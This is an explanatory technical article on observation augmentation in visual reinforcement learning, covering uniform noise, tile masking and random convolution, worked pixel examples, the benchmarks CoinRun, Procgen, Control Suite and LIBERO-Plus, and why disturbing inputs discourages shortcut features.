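# Observation augmentation in reinforcement learning: noise, tile masking and random convolutions

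## What is observation augmentation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Observation augmentation randomly changes the images an agent learns from during training, for example by adding noise to every pixel, blanking out square tiles, or applying a filter with random weights. It leaves the agent's actions and rewards unchanged. It is meant to produce an agent that still performs its task when colours, textures or backgrounds change. The idea comes from image classification, where training on altered copies of labelled images is a common remedy for overfitting, in which a model fits its training data closely but does poorly on new data.

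### Learning from images by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by acting and receiving rewards. At each step it gets an observation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Behind the observation lies a state, the actual positions and speeds of everything in the game or simulator. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal version. One function turns states into observations, and the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action, has access only to the observations. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. The return from step *t* is usually a discounted sum,

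*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

A still image does not show speed, so many systems give the agent a short stack of recent frames, often three, as a single observation.

The agent processes the image with a convolutional network. Small grids of weights, called filters, slide across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. Further layers do the same to the outputs of earlier layers, and the last layers use the results to choose an action. Training adjusts all these weights together, so the agent learns to interpret images and choose actions at the same time, mainly from reward.

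Many algorithms split the agent into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first gathers a rollout, a stretch of experience under the current policy. It then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic expected, and clips each change so that no single update moves the actor far. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses a typical configuration, in which 32 copies of a game each supply 256 steps and the algorithm passes over that batch three times before discarding it. Q-learning instead trains a critic to estimate the return that would follow each possible action, written *Q*(*o*, *a*) for observation *o* and action *a*, and the agent prefers the action with the highest estimate.

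### Observational overfitting

The reward doesn't specify which part of the image the agent should use. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear example in the platform game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agent trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving horizontally through them. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. The training levels unfold in much the same way each time, so the timer predicts how far the character has come and therefore which button to press next. The background also predicts progress, because it scrolls backwards as the character runs forwards.

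Two follow-up experiments support this reading. When the researchers showed the agent only the scoreboard, it still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they had stopped training with the full image. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, with a spread between runs of about 40. The gain is modest, though, and the agent could still rely on the clouds.

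Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting: the agent fits features of the image that have no bearing on how the environment works. They model an observation as

φ_θ(*s*) = *h*(*f*(*s*), *g*_θ(*s*)).

Here *s* is the state, and *f* produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character, the monsters and the items. The function *g*_θ produces decoration, which depends on the level θ, and *h* combines the two into one picture.

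A linear version of the model shows why a policy can score perfectly in training and still do badly on new levels. Suppose the useful features and the decoration each contain enough information to recover the state. In a single training level, a policy can then take a share α of its decision from the useful features and the remaining 1 − α from the decoration, and every value of α yields the same optimal behaviour and the same reward. In a new level the decoration encodes the state differently, so the share 1 − α pushes the action in a wrong direction. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not remove the decorative share introduced by random starting weights. In their multi-step simulations, the loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative dimensions, which is large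 in images. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that many policies fit the observed data, but few capture the underlying mechanism.

Performance can drop sharply even when the change is trivial to a human player. Lee and colleagues trained PPO agents on one level of CoinRun, another platform game, and then replaced only the background. The success rate fell from 100% to 34.6%, even though the layout, obstacles and controls were identical and the agents already had every skill the level required.

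### Visual generalisation, and what it leaves out

Visual generalisation means performing a learned task, without further training, when only its appearance has changed. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, where training and test environments differ only in their images. They describe even this problem as a significant challenge.

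Lee and colleagues distinguish generalisation to new appearances from generalisation to new dynamics, such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor, and to new structures, such as a maze with different corridors. The distinction matters for judging augmentation, because an agent that has only jumped narrow pits may need a different jump for a wide one, and recolouring its observations will not teach it that jump. Many popular tests change layout and appearance together, so a better score on them does not show which of the two the agent now handles.

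Researchers often report a generalisation gap, the return in seen environments minus the return in unseen ones. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting it only alongside the return in unseen environments. An agent that acts at random in both has a gap of zero, and a method can shrink the gap just by lowering the return in seen environments.

### What counts as augmentation

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, write an augmentation as a function τ that takes an observation *o* and random parameters ν and returns a changed observation:

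*o*_aug = τ(*o*; ν).

For tile masking, ν would hold the positions of the blanked squares, and for random convolution it would hold the filter's weights. Observation augmentation changes only *o*. The term excludes other forms of data augmentation that also alter the reward or generate whole sequences of experience.

Keeping the old action and reward assumes that they still fit the changed image, which can be wrong. Mirroring the image in a driving task, for example, makes a recorded left turn incorrect. Ma and colleagues state the ideal condition as *Q*(*o*, *a*) = *Q*(τ(*o*; ν), *a*), meaning that each action should be worth as much after the change as before it. Cropping the edges of a picture with the robot in the middle satisfies this well and helps an agent learn from less experience. But such a mild change adds little variety. Protecting the agent against new appearances requires stronger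 changes, which make value estimates noisier and training less stable. How well augmentation works therefore depends heavily on where the update uses the changed image.

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) helped popularise observation augmentation by presenting it as a plug-in for most existing algorithms. The augmentations it covered included cropping, colour changes, masked patches and random convolution.

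Domain randomisation has a similar purpose, but it changes the simulator so that scenes are rendered with new textures, lighting or colours, whereas augmentation edits the image after rendering. Lee and colleagues trained ordinary PPO agents in a 3D maze and tested them with unfamiliar walls and floors. Agents trained with one set of surfaces averaged 55.4 points, and those trained with 16 averaged 218.3, though results varied widely between runs. Domain randomisation therefore works to a degree, but it requires access to the simulator's internals. Augmentation needs only the image, so it can also be applied to recorded experience or a real camera, but it doesn't distinguish wall pixels from goal pixels. The two methods can have similar effects. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) covered random rectangles of the image with random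 colours and noted that the result closely resembled domain randomisation.

Observation augmentation differs from adding noise to actions, although both make training more random. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε instead of the one it chose. It therefore reaches different states and collects different rewards, which is why the rule is used for exploration. Augmentation changes only how events appear to the agent. Both methods can improve generalisation. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues got a larger improvement on new levels from random actions than from adding coloured rectangles to observations, although the agents with random actions also trained for twice as many steps.

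### The tests

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right within 1,000 steps. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the coin is the only reward. The score is the percentage of levels in which the agent gets the coin. A numeric seed determines each level, so researchers can generate as many as they like and hold some back for testing. Cobbe and colleagues trained a network of three convolutional layers on 100 levels, and it scored about 99% on those levels and 67% on unseen ones. With 16,000 training levels, the scores were 89% and 88%.

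Those unseen levels differ in layout as well as looks. Lee and colleagues built two stricter tests of visual generalisation. The small one uses the single level with new backgrounds described above. In the large one, agents train on 500 levels that use half of the available backgrounds, floors, characters and obstacles, and are tested on 1,000 different levels that use the other half. Scores from the three set-ups are not comparable, including those with random convolution. Both teams also painted two small squares in the top left corner of the image to show the agent its speed, so a disturbance that recolours or covers that corner would remove information the agent needs.

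**Procgen.** Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to 16 games, CoinRun among them. The generator varies layouts, artwork and the places and times at which objects appear. Agents train on 500 levels, or 200 in the easy setting, and the test draws on the full range of levels. Each game has its own points scale, so the overall score is an average of normalised returns,

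(*R* − *R*_min) / (*R*_max − *R*_min),

where *R* is the agent's average return and the two constants mark roughly the lowest and highest returns in that game. Zero is then about the bottom of the scale and one about the top. Procgen measures generalisation in the broad sense. Its seeds give the experimenter no way to change the artwork while the layout stays fixed, and Kirk and colleagues criticise purely generated benchmarks for this lack of control.

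*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) provides simulated bodies to control, such as a two-legged walker, a pole hinged on a cart, and a cup that must catch a ball on a string. In the benchmark tasks, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. The original suite has no visual test. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) added one, in which agents train in a single fixed scene and then face four kinds of change. Two of them, an easy and a hard version, randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the body. The other two use moving footage, which replaces only the sky in the easy version and the entire background in the hard one.

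Because the physics never changes, this is the cleanest of the four tests for visual generalisation. It also covers a wide range of difficulty. An agent trained with random cropping alone scored 636 on the walking task with easy colours, 400 with hard colours, 606 with easy video and 56 with hard video. Hansen and Wang suspect shadows are one cause of the low score on hard video, since the weaker agents tended to rely on them and they may be absent at test time. *V-Simba* (2026) still treats the underlying suite as a standard benchmark but drops its easy group of tasks for lack of difficulty, a judgement that concerns learning the tasks in their normal colours.

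**LIBERO-Plus.** The last test is for vision-language-action (VLA) models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most learn from demonstrations rather than reward. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with a robot arm, into 10,030 variants at five levels of difficulty. The variants change the lighting, background textures, image quality, camera position, arrangement of objects, starting pose of the arm or wording of the instruction. The score is the percentage of tasks completed.

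Only some of these changes test visual generalisation. *LoopVLA* (2026) separates low-level visual changes (lighting, background and image noise) from changes of viewpoint, scene composition and instruction. Moving the camera leaves the task the same but shifts every object in the picture, an effect that neither noise nor a colour filter imitates. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models in the original study, completed 97.1% of the unaltered tasks, 92.4% with new backgrounds, 76.7% with degraded images and 59.7% with a moved camera.

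Overall scores have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the changes, against 98.2% in the original setting. Totals from different papers may not be exactly comparable. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), for instance, counts every task equally but runs a sample of 1,506 tasks rather than the full set. The separate scores for lighting, background and image noise are more informative than any total for judging noise, masking and random convolution.

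## What do noise, tile masking and random convolution do to an image?

The agent receives an image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale or three per pixel (red, green and blue) in colour. Uniform noise shifts each number slightly, tile masking sets blocks of numbers to zero, and random convolution replaces each number with a randomly weighted sum of nearby pixel values. Below, 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Programs usually get this scale by dividing the stored values by 255.

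An 8 × 8 pixel greyscale patch, cut from a larger dark area, can illustrate all three augmentations. The background has a value of 0.2, and a bright square of 4 × 4 pixels in the middle has a value of 0.8. The table shows how each augmentation changes the fourth row of the patch, which runs through the square.

| Fourth row, pixel by pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
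| Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uniform noise, *a* = 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Tile masking, 2-pixel tiles | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random convolution | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Convolution, then masking, then noise | −0.03 | −0.25 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.52 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

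### Uniform noise

The formula is

*o*′ = *o* + *e*, with each entry of *e* drawn independently from [−*a*, *a*].

The program draws an array of random numbers with the same shape as the image and adds it to the image. In a colour image each channel gets its own number, so the result looks like coloured speckle. Some values may fall below 0 or above 1, and the program can leave them or clip them to that range. Clipping slightly brightens very dark areas. In a black region it cuts off the negative half of the noise, so with *a* = 0.2 the region becomes 0.05 brighter on average.

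The main choice is the range of the noise. The table's value of 0.2 comes from *Self-supervised network distillation* (Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš, 2023), a study of novelty detection, and equals 51 of the 255 brightness steps. At worst, a pixel of the bright square drops to 0.6 and a ground pixel rises to 0.4, so their brightness ranges never overlap. The same is true of any two regions whose contrast is larger than 2*a*.

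Fainter differences can survive too if they cover enough pixels. The noise has a standard deviation of *a*/√3, here about 0.115, and averaging over a block of nine pixels cuts it to about 0.04. A convolutional network can easily do this averaging. Noise therefore hides detail that is both faint and small, such as the grain of a texture, but does little to hide the overall colour of a wall or a sky.

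A sensible range also depends on what the numbers measure. Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to numerical readings from simulated robots rather than to images, with ranges as small as ±0.001. They also varied the noise rate, the probability that a time step receives any noise, from 0.01 to 1.

### Tile masking

Here the program multiplies the image by a mask of zeros and ones that is constant within each tile:

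*o*′(*x*, *y*) = *m*(*x*, *y*) · *o*(*x*, *y*).

Tile masking divides the image into squares *k* pixels wide and, for each square, sets the mask to 0 with probability *q* and to 1 otherwise. All colour channels share the mask. A second probability can control whether an image is masked at all. The two are easy to confuse because a paper may give only "*p* = 0.5".

Blanking whole squares makes the network's task harder than blanking the same number of scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) gives this as the reason for masking square regions. The neighbours of a single missing pixel nearly determine its value, but when a whole tile is missing, the network has to rely on more distant parts of the image.

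Tile size determines what disappears but not how much disappears on average, since the expected hidden share is *q* for any *k*. In the example, the bright square covers exactly four tiles of 2 pixels. With *q* = 0.5, it vanishes completely in one image out of 16, and usually the mask hides only part of it. A single tile of 8 pixels would cover the entire patch, so the square would vanish half the time. Pecháč and colleagues used several sizes, from 2 to 16 pixels, which mixes small gaps with the loss of whole objects.

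Tile masking leaves every pixel outside the blank tiles unchanged, so colour, texture and layout survive there. Inside the tiles it erases everything, which may include a whole small object. This can break the assumption that the old action still fits the changed image. If the mask hides the only obstacle ahead, for example, the image no longer shows the reason for the agent's jump. The blank tiles are also black, because their pixels are set to zero. They create edges that belong to no object on the example's grey ground, but would be invisible on a black ground. A hidden object would then look the same as an absent one.

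### Random convolution

Lee and colleagues introduced random convolution to reinforcement learning as a single layer placed in front of the agent's network. For output channel *c*, the layer computes

*o*′_c(*x*, *y*) = Σ φ_{c,d,u,v} · *o*_d(*x* + *u*, *y* + *v*),

where the sum runs over the input channels *d* and over *u* and *v* from −1 to 1, which together cover a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The procedure has four steps:

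1. With probability α, keep the image as it is. Formally, the layer then uses the identity filter, which copies each pixel.
2. Otherwise, draw every weight φ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Add a border one pixel wide, so that the output has the same size as the input, and slide the filter across the image.
4. Give the result to the agent. Training never adjusts these weights, and the next draw replaces them.

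Lee and colleagues set α to 0.1, because training on nothing but randomised images can make learning harder.

A 3×3 filter for a colour image has 81 weights, because each of the three output channels combines nine positions in each of the three input channels. The filter therefore mixes colours as well as neighbouring pixels. For example, the new red channel might be mostly the old green channel minus some of the old blue.

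Lee and colleagues draw the filter weights with standard deviation σ = √(2/(*n*_in + *n*_out)), and describe *n*_in and *n*_out as the numbers of input and output channels. For a colour image, which has three channels, this gives σ = √(2/6), or about 0.577. The usual implementation of this rule, known as Xavier initialisation, also counts the nine filter positions, so both numbers are 27 and σ is about 0.192. The smaller value is very likely the intended one, because Lee and colleagues chose the rule to keep the variance of the image roughly unchanged, and 0.577 would make typical output values three times too large. *data_augs.py*, a public code file adapted from an implementation of random convolution for Procgen, calls the standard Xavier routine and so uses the smaller value. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020)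 uses a different formula, 1/√(input channels × filter height × filter width), which also gives 0.192.

**The example.** A greyscale image has one channel, so the filter has nine weights and σ is 1/3. Suppose the draw gives the rows (0.3, −0.5, 0.1), (0.4, −0.6, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.1, −0.3). In the fourth row of the patch, the pixels directly above and below each position have the same values as the row itself, so the weights in each column can simply be added up. The column totals are 0.5, −1.0 and 0. Each output is therefore half the left neighbour minus the pixel itself:

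- on the ground, 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1;
- inside the square, 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.4;
- at the square's left edge, 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.7;
- just past its right edge, 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2.

The bright square is now darker than the ground, but it is still a mostly flat shape in the same place. A network can process negative values without difficulty. Printed examples of random convolution look like ordinary pictures because Lee and colleagues rescaled the colours for display.

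Random convolution turns a flat area with value *v* into one with value *v* times the sum of the filter's weights, wherever the area lies in the image. Two areas of the same colour therefore still match afterwards, at least away from their edges, where the filter mixes in the surroundings. Lee and colleagues give the example of a puzzle where coloured keys open doors of the same colour. An agent can still solve it under random convolution, because a key and its door change colour together.

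Random convolution doesn't preserve absolute colour, so Lee and colleagues expect their method to fail when good and bad objects differ only in colour. They tested it on a version of CoinRun with a gold coin to collect and a silver one to avoid. The agent learned the task, but the map was fixed, so it could tell the coins apart by location. For harder cases, they suggest raising α so that more images keep their true colours.

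An image can also lose most of its contrast by chance. If the weights add up to almost zero, every flat area comes out close to zero and only outlines remain. With a greyscale image and nine weights, the contrast between flat areas falls below a tenth of its original size in about 8% of draws. In colour the chance is about one in 700, because all three output channels would have to lose the contrast at once.

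Xu and colleagues give a more general reason why shapes survive. They treat each neighbourhood as a list of numbers (27 for a 3 × 3 colour patch) and the filter as a random linear map that turns the list into three numbers. Such maps roughly preserve distances, so neighbourhoods that looked alike still tend to look alike afterwards, and the boundary between two different regions tends to stay where it was. Xu and colleagues also proved limits on how far the map can stretch or shrink these distances, but the limits are too wide to guarantee much. For 1,000 neighbourhoods and weights with a standard deviation of 1, the proved range at 90% probability runs from 0.01 to 5.8 times the original distance. The range was narrower in a simulation on 1,000 real images, where the middle 80% of pairs fell between 0.56 and 2.87 times the original distance. That is still a fivefold spread, so some boundaries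 become much fainter than others.

The width of a random convolution's filter determines how much of an image's shape survives. A 1 × 1 filter only recolours each pixel, so every outline stays sharp. A larger filter scrambles any pattern smaller than itself. In a picture of cobblestones, Xu and colleagues show that a small filter largely keeps the outlines of the stones, while a large one distorts them. They pick a width at random for each image, from 1 to 7 pixels in their main experiments. *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that large filters can distort the content enough to hinder learning. The same width also has a larger effect in a smaller image. Three pixels are about 5% of the width of the 64-pixel frames that Lee and colleagues used, but only a little over 1% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. In the smaller frame, a three-pixel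 filter would scramble a projectile two pixels wide along with the texture.

Xu and colleagues also tested a gentler version, which blends the original image with its filtered copy in random proportions to produce a partly filtered image. With Lee and colleagues' α, each image is either fully filtered or left unchanged.

### How often to redraw the filter

A filter that never changed would add no variety, since the agent would just learn the task in the new colours. Published methods redraw the filter at very different rates. Lee and colleagues draw one per training iteration and use it for all the parallel copies of the game and for the update, so thousands of steps share the same filter. In image classification, *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* describes drawing a new filter for each mini-batch, the small set of images used for a single update. *data_augs.py*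 draws one for every observation in the batch.

When the random filters are redrawn often, each update uses images with many different looks, so it cannot fit just one of them. Frequent redrawing also takes time because the code has to build and apply the filters one after another. In a comparison by Laskin and colleagues, random convolution added about 46 minutes to 100,000 training steps, compared with 32 for cropping and 5 for mirroring.

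### Keeping motion readable

When an observation is a stack of frames, the agent has to work out speed from the differences between them. All frames in the stack must therefore receive the same disturbance: the same noise values, the same mask or the same filter. For convolution this follows from linearity. Writing ∗ for the filtering operation,

φ ∗ *o*ₜ − φ ∗ *o*ₜ₋₁ = φ ∗ (*o*ₜ − *o*ₜ₋₁).

Away from the movement, the difference between frames is zero both before and after filtering. Suppose the bright square moves one pixel to the right. In the original row, only pixels 3 and 7 change. After the example filter, only pixels 3, 4, 7 and 8 change, so the movement is still easy to locate.

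If the second frame gets a different filter, whose weights add up to 0.5 instead of −0.5, the motionless ground jumps from −0.1 to 0.1, and the entire scene seems to change at once. Separate noise has a similar effect on a smaller scale. With *a* = 0.2, the difference between two identical pixels can range from −0.4 to 0.4, whereas shared noise cancels exactly if the program doesn't clip it. Separate masks make tiles blink on and off, which can look like objects appearing and vanishing. With a shared mask, however, the agent can no longer recover a hidden object from the previous frame.

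Laskin and colleagues follow this rule by varying the disturbance between observations in a batch but keeping it fixed across the frames of each stack. With PPO, they also keep it consistent over time. For convolution, *data_augs.py* passes every frame of a stack through the same filter. Hansen and Wang also keep their random cropping consistent over time.

### Applying them in sequence

The order of the three operations matters because convolving after masking would blur the edges of the blank tiles, and convolving after adding noise would mix the random numbers of neighbouring pixels, so they would no longer be independent. Pecháč and colleagues list convolution first, then masking, then noise, and the last row of the table follows that order.

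The last row also shows how one disturbance can make another more harmful. On the original patch, noise of ±0.2 could never make a ground pixel look like part of the square, because the contrast was 0.6. The filter reduced that contrast to 0.3, which is less than 2*a*. The square should now be darker than the ground, but after the noise, a ground pixel at −0.25 is darker than a pixel of the square at −0.22. The mask has also removed two of the four pixels that could have helped show which region is darker.

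### Close variants

The same experiments include several related techniques. *Gaussian noise* adds numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so most are small but their size has no fixed limit. *Random amplitude scaling* multiplies the input by a random factor, for example between 0.8 and 1.2. Researchers mainly use it on positions and speeds, where it preserves the sign of each number.

*Cutout* inserts a black rectangle instead of masking a grid of tiles, and its coloured version fills the rectangle with a random colour. Implementations differ. Lee and colleagues insert zero to five coloured boxes, while *data_augs.py* inserts one and derives its position from its size, so the top left corner of the image always stays visible.

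*Colour jitter* randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, and sometimes hue. Lee and colleagues vary the first three between 0.5 and 1.5 times their original values. Colour jitter alters an image's colours more mildly than random convolution does, because it doesn't mix neighbouring pixels and can't swap colour channels arbitrarily.

*Random overlay* blends the observation with an unrelated picture. Hansen and Wang introduced it, weighting the two images equally and drawing the second from a collection of 1.8 million scenes. More recent robotics papers also use it. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) gives the original image a weight of 60%, and *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) randomly crops and flips the overlays. Papers define the blending coefficient α differently. Sun and colleagues use it for the weight of the original image,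 while *Dream to Generalize* (2025) uses it for the weight of the unrelated picture.

*Random shift* moves the image by a few pixels. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* pads an 84 × 84 image by 4 pixels on each side, repeating the border pixels, and then cuts out a random 84 × 84 window. Colours and textures stay the same except in a thin strip at the edges.

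## Why would disturbing the input make an agent attend to what matters?

During training, several features of an image may predict the right action, some of them only by accident. A disturbance changes the image at random while the right action stays the same, so any feature it scrambles stops predicting that action. Relying on that feature causes errors, and each update shifts weight towards features the disturbance leaves intact. The agent ends up giving the scrambled feature little weight, so it is less likely to be misled if that feature looks different in a new environment. This explanation holds only if some intact feature predicts the action and the network can learn to use it.

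### A toy agent with two features

Suppose the right action *t* is +1 (jump) or −1 (wait), equally often. The agent sees a colour feature and a shape feature, each also +1 or −1, and computes

*y* = *w*₁ · colour + *w*₂ · shape.

It jumps if *y* is positive, and training minimises the average of (*y* − *t*)².

If both features always equal *t* in training, any weights with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 give zero error. The same ambiguity arises in the linear model by Song and colleagues, where the reward could not separate useful features from decoration. If a disturbance replaces the colour feature with a coin flip, zero error requires the output to be right whether or not the coin agrees with *t*, so *w*₂ + *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ − *w*₁ = 1. The only solution is *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1.

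The feature that survives the disturbance is often less reliable than the accidental one. Suppose shape matches the right action in 90% of images, perhaps because something partly hides the obstacle in the rest, while colour matches it in all of them. The disturbance sets the colour by coin flip in 90% of images, the share that Lee and colleagues filter, so colour now matches the right action in 55%.

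| Training | Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Correct, training colours | Correct, reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Colour disturbed | 0.04 | 0.80 | 90% | 90% |

Without the disturbance, the agent ignores shape because colour alone is enough for perfect performance. Adding the disturbance lowers its performance in the training colours by ten percentage points, but the reversal no longer affects how well it does.

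A similar effect appears outside vision. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learned through reinforcement learning to call a tool whenever a superficial cue appeared in the prompt, whether or not the task needed the tool. The habit was stronger when the cue and task were more closely correlated, and it largely disappeared when the correlation was below about 80%. That threshold comes from synthetic text tasks and may not carry over to images, but it suggests that a disturbance can discourage the use of a cue without destroying it entirely.

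### Noise as a penalty on steep responses

For uniform noise, Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that adding a little noise to a network's inputs has the same effect as adding a penalty to its training error. Tikhonov regularisation penalises functions that vary sharply, so training with noise favours smoother ones.

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for image *x*, and let *t* be the target. Add noise *e* that has mean zero and variance *s*² in every pixel, independently. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

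*f*(*x* + *e*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Σᵢ *e*ᵢ *f*ᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ *e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ,

where *f*ᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to pixel *i*, and *f*ᵢⱼ are the second derivatives. Subtract *t*, square the result and average over the noise. The terms with a single *e*ᵢ average to zero, as do the products for two different pixels, while *e*ᵢ² averages to *s*². To second order in the noise, this leaves

(*f*(*x*) − *t*)² + *s*² Σᵢ *f*ᵢ² + *s*² (*f*(*x*) − *t*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢᵢ.

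The last term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop's contribution was to show that it drops out at the minimum. A sufficiently flexible network that minimises squared error outputs the average target for each input, give or take a correction of order *s*². The average of *f*(*x*) − *t* is therefore itself of order *s*², and the whole term is of order *s*⁴. What remains is the ordinary error plus

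*s*² Σᵢ *f*ᵢ²,

the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient. (Bishop puts a factor of ½ in front of the error, so the penalty in that version carries one too.)

Uniform noise between −*a* and *a* has variance *a*²/3. For the range of ±0.2 in the earlier example, this is 0.04/3, or about 0.0133.

For a linear agent, the penalty favours cues that cover many pixels or change strongly. Suppose the agent's output must change by 1 when *N* pixels each change by *d*. The penalty is smallest when each pixel has a weight of 1/(*Nd*), which gives *s*²/(*Nd*²). Using a projectile of four pixels with a contrast of 0.6 then incurs a penalty of 0.0093. Using a sky of 1,000 pixels that differs between situations by only 0.1 incurs 0.0013, about a seventh as much. Noise discourages reliance on small, faint details, but it can also push the agent towards the sky and away from the projectile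 if the sky happens to predict the right action.

The derivation assumes small noise, but ±0.2 is a fifth of the brightness scale in each direction, so the formula is only a rough guide for a deep network. It also assumes squared error, which suits a critic learning to predict returns, although the critic's targets change during training. Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the usual error for classifiers, but neither version applies to PPO's clipped objective for the actor.

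### Masking spreads reliance, random convolution removes colour

Tile masking penalises an agent for relying on any single tile. Suppose *n* tiles each carry the same cue with value *t*, and the mask hides each tile with probability one half. If the agent uses only one tile, its lowest possible average squared error is 0.5. If it spreads its weight evenly over all *n*, the lowest error is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.33 for two tiles and 0.1 for nine. Training therefore favours agents that use several tiles, so that losing one does little harm.

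This calculation holds whether or not the cues are relevant to the task. Clouds and wall colours occupy many tiles, so a mask rarely hides them completely, while a small obstacle may fit inside one tile and disappear when that tile is masked. Masking should therefore help most when the agent relies on one compact shortcut, such as a scoreboard, and least when the shortcut fills the background.

Random convolution comes closest to the coin flip in the toy agent. The sum of a filter's weights sets the new value of a flat area, and that sum is as likely to be negative as positive. Across many filters, the area's brightness or colour therefore no longer predicts anything, but the boundaries between areas and whether two areas match still do. Random convolution does less to discourage the agent from relying on texture, because a small filter scrambles only fine patterns.

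Lee and colleagues also tried placing the random layer deeper in the network, where it disturbs more abstract features. Performance on unseen CoinRun levels fell as they moved it to higher layers. This fits the argument, since a network would represent obstacles and gaps in its higher layers, and the disturbance should leave those features alone.

### Dogs, cats and reversed colours

Lee and colleagues tested the idea most directly on an image classification task with a shortcut deliberately built into the data. They sorted photographs of dogs and cats by coat colour and trained a standard ResNet-18 network on 10,047 images of bright dogs and dark cats. The 5,738 test images showed dark dogs and bright cats. A classifier that used only brightness would get every training image right and every test image wrong.

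| Training images | Accuracy, original pairing | Accuracy, reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.0% | 40.3% |
| Cutout | 95.9% | 41.2% |
| Colour jitter | 95.2% | 43.5% |
| Random inversion of brightness | 91.0% | 47.1% |
| Greyscale | 96.4% | 70.9% |
| Random convolution | 95.9% | 84.4% |

The figures are averages of three runs, with a spread of 4.5 points for random convolution and 15.1 for inversion. Cutout made almost no difference, as expected, because covering a rectangle leaves the animal's colour visible everywhere else. Random convolution more than doubled accuracy on the reversed pairing without lowering it on the original one. An earlier method by other researchers reached 90.3%, but it used labels for the bias and a network already trained on a large collection of photographs.

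Converting the images to greyscale by averaging the three colour channels achieved about 70% of the gain from random convolution, without any random filter. Averaging keeps bright coats bright and dark coats dark, so much of the shortcut was probably hue rather than brightness. The experiment is also easier than reinforcement learning in that every image comes with its correct label, so the training signal does not depend on the network's own earlier choices.

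### Evidence from inside the agents

Lee and colleagues examined an agent's internal features in the single-level version of CoinRun. Human players recorded runs through the level, some with backgrounds the agent had seen in training and some with unseen ones. The researchers took a frame from a seen run and found the frame in an unseen run with the most similar features in the agent's last hidden layer. They then matched that frame back to the seen run in the same way. If the result was within one step of the original frame, the original counted as cycle-consistent. High consistency means that the agent represents the same moment in the level similarly, whatever the background.

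On the first consistency test, ordinary PPO scored 18.9% and random convolution scored 67.8%. On a stricter test, which passes through a third run in both directions, they scored 4.4% and 43.3%. The random convolution figures include an extra training term that explicitly pulls the features of filtered and unfiltered images together, but without it the method still scored 64.7% and 39.3%. Cutout reached 27.8% on the first test and colour jitter 32.2%. Greyscale, which helped with dogs and cats, scored 17.7%, no better than plain PPO. The four methods with the highest consistency on the first test also had the four highest success rates on unseen backgrounds.

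Cycle-consistency measures invariance, but the agent's features must also contain the information it needs to act. An agent whose features recorded only the distance travelled would score perfectly on cycle-consistency and still run into obstacles.

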